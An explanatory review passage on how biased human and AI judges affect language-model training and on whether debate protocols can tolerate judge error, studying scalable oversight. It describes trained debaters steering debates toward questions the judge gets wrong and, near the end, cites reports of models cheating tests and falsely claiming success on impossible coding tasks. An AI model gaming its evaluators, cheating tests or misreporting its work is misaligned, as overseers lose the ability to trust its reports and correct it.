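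Experimenters mostly test these methods on random errors. *CompassDPO* (2026) flips up to 30% of labels at random. *PORT* (2026) includes errors that it calls systematic, but the chance of a flip depends on the gap in reward between the answers, so the errors don't favour any feature. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) instead flips labels according to length so that shorter answers win more often, and its method predicts test preferences better than other robust methods do. This is encouraging evidence for one artificial bias, but it does not show that the method removed the bias.

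### Replacing human comparisons

Developers can avoid human raters' biases by using an AI model to compare answers instead. They give the model a prompt, two answers and a list of written rules, and train on its verdicts. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules or on oversight by AI models. The new assumption is that the rules describe the target preference and that the model applies them without serious bias.

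AI judges have biases too, but these are easier to measure because a researcher can ask the same judge thousands of questions. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested seven language models for nine biases. They recorded each judge's verdict on two answers, then asked again after changing something that should not matter, such as by swapping the order of the answers, adding a fake citation, or noting that 90% of people prefer answer B. Judges sometimes change their verdicts by chance, so the researchers also repeated the original question and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed without any alteration. They reported a bias only if it clearly affected more than 5 verdicts in 100.

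Swapping the order of the answers hardly changed the verdicts of the five judges released in 2026, but it changed those of all eight typed decision models. These are a newer and cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Each showed bias in three to eight of twelve tests. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Several models also favored an answer when told that most people preferred it or that a famous model had written it.

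Every judge had written instructions to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names, so such instructions are clearly not enough to prevent these biases. The two kinds of judge also tended to fail on the same prompts, which limits what a developer would gain by combining them.

Evidence on whether AI judges favour longer answers is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot questions, but warns that other instructions or tasks could give different results. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most judges favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. Claude and GPT-4o penalised filler but rewarded more complete answers. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that judges assessing both images and text are more biased towards wordy answers than towards answers in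 a particular position, and tend to favour their own output.

Lukassen and colleagues tested nine biases, but did not test agreement with a user's false belief. Frankel and colleagues cite earlier evidence that AI judges favour sycophantic answers, so a developer cannot assume that replacing human raters with an AI judge removes this bias. A judge trained on human preferences may well have learned the bias from them.

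Automatic checks do not favour confident or flattering answers, but they exist only for tasks such as code, formal proofs and mathematics problems with known solutions. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a reward based on such a check still favours agreement with a false belief, the check is badly specified. Using these rewards therefore assumes that the check captures everything that matters, but tests of code can miss bugs.

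Creative writing and most personal advice can't be checked this way, and the restaurant owner's question can be checked only partly. A program could verify the arithmetic in her forecast, but not whether her plan is wise or whether an answer breaks the bad news well.

### Changing how people label

Developers can also try to collect less biased comparisons in the first place. If Shapira and colleagues are right that bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, asking someone else to label the answers should reduce it. Suppose a prompt's author holds a misconception, and the answer that corrects it has a true reward 0.5 higher than the answer that agrees with it. Suppose also that people who share the misconception overrate the agreeing answer by 1.0 relative to the correction. The correction then wins 38% of comparisons when the prompt's author judges. If independent raters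 judge instead, and only 30% of them share the misconception while the rest are unbiased, it wins 55%.

This proposal is an untested conjecture. Researchers could test it directly by asking authors and strangers to label the same pairs of answers. Even if the proposal works, it would do little about misconceptions that most people share, or about raters who choose the agreeable answer because it seems kinder. A stranger may also know less about what the author wanted.

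Singhal and colleagues list other proposals, such as asking raters only questions they can easily answer or giving them an AI assistant, but consider it unclear how practical either would be on a large scale. Easy questions would probably make the labels more accurate, but the reward model would then have to extrapolate to hard questions, where people are most easily misled. An assistant helps only if its own mistakes do not mislead the rater.

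Developers could also make better use of graded scales. *Beyond Binary Preferences* models raters' grades using thresholds learned from the data. For example, raters might usually say "slightly better" when two answers differ in reward by 0.5 to 2, and "significantly better" when they differ by more than 2. Its models predicted the rater's level to within one step about 85% of the time. A middle option also spares unsure raters from inventing a preference. But grades do not correct bias, because a rater who likes agreement can call the agreeable answer "significantly better", and the reward model will learn that preference too.

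## Debate when the judge makes errors

An AI assistant can help a rater only if it does not mislead them, and debate is meant to prevent this by giving the assistant an opponent. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer the same question and take turns making statements, and a person then decides which of them won. If one system defends the restaurant owner's forecast and the other attacks it, the judge doesn't have to read the whole spreadsheet, because the critic can point to the cell where the sum is wrong. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, training on the judge's verdicts should reward honesty.

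### What the theory assumes about the judge

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a long procedure that would settle a question but is impractical to run in full, with many steps that call for human judgement. One system writes out every step, the other names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the procedure is.

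The basic version assumes that the judge always answers the same question in the same way, and it defines the "correct" outcome as the one that the full procedure would reach with this judge's answers. The theorem still holds for a judge who consistently mistakes confidence for accuracy, but debate then reproduces the result of a long procedure full of that judge's mistakes. To conclude that the result is true, a developer must also assume that the judge's answers are right or that the procedure reaches the truth despite wrong ones. The guarantee therefore relies on accurate judging, whereas Zhao and colleagues assumed perfect feedback only for the sake of argument.

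A second version allows random error by giving each possible answer a fixed probability. Suppose an AI system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude studies with clear flaws. It states that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in one study. If its opponent disputes this, raters vote on the study, and the first system wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side wins at least 60% of these debates. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that figure.

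This version does not correct for bias. If a shared bias leads 62% of raters to approve of a bad step, then 62% counts as the correct figure under the theorem, and a system wins by stating it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some questions.

Their proof also needs the procedure to be stable, which means that small changes in the judge's probabilities cannot add up to a large change in the outcome. Suppose a plan passes only if the judge approves all 20 of its steps. If the judge approves each step 99% of the time, the plan passes 82% of the time, but at 97% per step it passes only 54% of the time. The number of judgements required grows with the square of the outcome's sensitivity to such changes. Even when the outcome changes by no more than the steps do, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgements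 of the disputed step, so the theorem describes how the number of judgements grows but does not provide a practical design. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on earlier protocols, but its protocol also covers only problems that break down into subproblems in a sufficiently stable way.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer must show before relying on debate. They expect random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones. A developer could run trial debates in mathematics and check the judges' verdicts, but judges who do well there may do worse on questions without known answers. Buhl and colleagues do not know how low the systematic error has to be, and they expect good human input to be among the hardest things to obtain.

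### Letting the challenger overwrite answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way to tolerate some bias without knowing which questions it affects. He assumes only that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. One debater, Alice, tries to establish a claim, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it.

1. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of all questions.
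2. If the debate reaches a question in that set, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.
3. On every other question, the judge's answer stands.

Suppose Alice's claim is false, but the judge's mistakes would let her win. Bob can choose exactly the questions the judge gets wrong and fill in the correct answers, since they are few enough to fit in his set. Alice then effectively faces a judge who makes no mistakes, and she loses if the original debate works with such a judge.

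Bob can also overwrite correct answers, so some true claims will lose. If Alice's case for the restaurant depends on a single judgement about its location, Bob can reverse that judgement. If she has five separate lines of evidence and any three would be enough, he has to defeat at least three. Irving concludes that, with debaters of unlimited ability, Alice wins if and only if she has an argument that survives errors on any fraction ε of questions. If she loses, she has not established her claim, but it may still be true.

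In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use a similar condition to do without the second debater. They call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change, which allows a checker to test a sample of the answers instead of all of them. They consider robustness a natural requirement because human judgement is error-prone, and suggest meeting it by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people.

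A majority vote reduces random errors but not a bias the voters share. To withstand such a bias, Alice needs lines of evidence that do not all depend on the same kind of judgement.

Bob's set would usually be too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate, called Cliff, and asking Cliff whether to overwrite each question as it comes up. Resetting Cliff after every answer keeps the answers consistent, and a random sample of questions can show whether Cliff overwrites too many. But Cliff would need to have anticipated much of the debate before it began, and Irving is not sure how to avoid this. Debaters with limited abilities could also protect only against errors that follow a pattern simple enough to describe efficiently.

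### How debaters can concentrate the errors

The rules do not specify which questions the fraction ε refers to. A judge may rarely be wrong about the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters choose their own questions. When a claim is false, its defender can win only if the judge makes a mistake, so training rewards that debater for steering the debate towards questions the judge gets wrong. The table shows the effect for a judge who is wrong on 1% of everyday questions.

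| How often debaters pick a question the judge gets wrong, relative to other questions | Judge's error rate in debates |
|---|---|
| Equally often | 1% |
| 10 times as often | 9% |
| 100 times as often | 50% |
| 1,000 times as often | 91% |

Irving therefore warns that a low error rate on everyday questions is not enough for safety.

Suppose the judge's error rate in debates has risen to 50%. If Bob may overwrite 1% of the questions that come up in debates, he can correct only about one in fifty of the judge's mistakes. If he may instead overwrite 1% of everyday questions, he can correct all the mistakes, provided he knows where they are. But he could then also block almost any true claim. For example, if there are a million equally common everyday questions, Bob can overwrite 10,000 of them. If Alice's argument depends on 2,000, he can reject every answer she needs.

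The researcher Wei Dai makes a similar point in a comment on Irving's post. He imagines replacing the human judge with a black box that determines whether any computer program will eventually stop. Only a tiny fraction of its answers are relevant to any particular program, so Bob could overwrite all of those, and Alice could establish only what she could prove without the black box. Irving's reply does not address this analogy.

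Developers can see which questions trained debaters ask, though they may not know the distribution of everyday questions. They could therefore try to measure the judge's error rate on the debaters' questions, but they would have to repeat the measurement as training changed those questions.

### Measuring the error rate

Dai's other objection is that nobody can measure ε without knowing the right answers, and debate is meant for questions where nobody knows them. Irving replies that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on a team of experts with plenty of time. Comparing ordinary judges with such a team would give some idea of ε, but would miss any mistakes that both groups make. If judges disagree with the experts on 1% of questions, and both are wrong on another 2%, the measured error rate is 1% but the true rate is at least 2%.

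Irving also suggests choosing ε by raising it until the system stops making progress on some useful task, such as safety research, and then lowering it slightly. He admits that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the most judge error that a developer can guard against while the system still makes progress on the task, which may be less than the error that judges actually make.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argues that theorists need a much more detailed account of human error than a single fraction. Tired or rushed judges may make mostly random mistakes, while manipulation can produce highly predictable errors, and an AI system could learn to tell the two kinds apart.

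### Do people judge better with AI help?

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether simple forms of AI help make people better at spotting an AI model's mistakes. In their main experiment, 106 freelancers in the UK each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right, then read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of researching the question online without AI tools, they gave a final estimate.

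Participants knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. About half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answers. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups could have done about as well by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave.

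Participants moved towards GPT-4's answer less strongly when it was wrong, so they could partly tell good answers from bad ones. Even so, researching online made them more confident in its wrong answers. A person who weighed evidence correctly would, on average, lose confidence in a wrong answer as they learned more. Participants' notes suggest that many treated a failure to find contradictory evidence as confirmation. Experts thought that only 39% of the research questions written for GPT-4's wrong answers would help a non-expert find the right answer.

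Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. This is plausible, but every participant saw GPT-4's answer before doing research, so the experiment cannot show how they would have read the same sources without seeing it first. Also, GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, so misleading or incomplete sources on a few of them could account for part of the effect.

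The result matters for proposals to rely more on confident raters. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* agenda, published to encourage research on human supervision, includes the question of whether giving confident judgements more weight would improve training. If doing research makes people more confident in an AI model's mistakes, this weighting could give those mistakes more influence on training.

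An earlier experiment by the same researchers came closer to debate. They describe it fully in an extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). Each of 192 participants answered four questions on similar topics after chatting freely with GPT-3.5. Half first read two AI-written arguments, one for each possible answer.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |
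| Participants who chatted with it | 69% |
| Participants who read both arguments, then chatted | 73% |

Participants who had not read the arguments did significantly worse than GPT-3.5 alone. Those who had read them did not do significantly worse than the model, but their advantage over the other participants was not statistically significant. The arguments made people less inclined to accept the model's answer, and in an exploratory analysis they improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. They also made people's probability estimates slightly less accurate overall. Reading both sides may therefore make people less likely to defer to the model when it is wrong, but lead them to do somewhat worse when it is right.

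Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. That seemed to show that ordinary people could question a model and spot its mistakes. But on a test of factual knowledge, conversations that ended in a correct answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 participant messages compared with 5.6 for incorrect answers, and participants did best when they sent no messages.

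One possible explanation is that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. This strategy would get 79% right, compared with 70% for the model alone, without the person evaluating any arguments. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The evidence is indirect, since harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. The pattern did not appear in a second task, where participants had no time to finish the long stories they were asked about and so could rarely have known the answers themselves.

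None of these experiments tested a full debate with several rounds, and Recchia and colleagues say their results reveal little about the promise of more sophisticated methods. The participants were also not experts. Their error rate of about 26% was for whole questions, and judges might do much better on the small steps a debate would ask them to judge.

Earlier experiments were more encouraging. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that judges with limited access to a text could work out the truth by following debates about it. But such experiments typically compare debate with advice from a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time, so judges who trust the expert get 50% right. If the adviser is instead a model that is right 75% of the time, judges who trust it get 75% right, which is harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test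 in which human judges using a method like debate did better than judges who heard a frontier model argue for the answer it had chosen itself.

### Errors that reviewers miss

As models improve, their remaining mistakes may also become harder to find. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make their successors safe. They argue that this research could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system even if no agent tries to sabotage the research. Much of the work involves tasks that lack clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much larger one. If developers train agents on human approval, the training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

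This could be misleading. Suppose an agent's work contains 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Suppose also that each round of training eliminates the kinds of error that reviewers caught in the previous round.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors reviewers catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
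| After one round | 5 | 45 | 9 | 18% |
| After two rounds | 0.5 | 40.5 | 4.5 | 11% |

Reviewers see the number of errors fall by 91%, but the true number has fallen by only 59%. The outcome would be worse if training also taught the agent to turn obvious errors into subtle ones.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors to be harder to find than human researchers' errors for other reasons. Agents may make mistakes that no person would make, produce more work than reviewers can check carefully, or rely on arguments that people cannot follow. In most fields, experiments eventually expose such mistakes, but a mistaken judgement that a powerful AI system is safe could cause a catastrophe before anyone discovers the error.

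Debate could help by breaking a difficult judgement into smaller ones, but experts will still disagree about some of these. Bowkis and colleagues say that current methods assume a person can judge each part correctly. Breaking up the task is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true of safety research.

People can judge each part of an argument correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion if they combine those judgements badly. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, the probability is 10%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate methods have no satisfactory way to account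 for such shared uncertainty.

Bowkis and colleagues support their case mainly by reasoning, and have not measured whether training concentrates errors where reviewers miss them. They cite company reports that, when given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These cases show that recent models still produce misleading work, but developers caught them, so they are not examples of undetected errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which one team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them.
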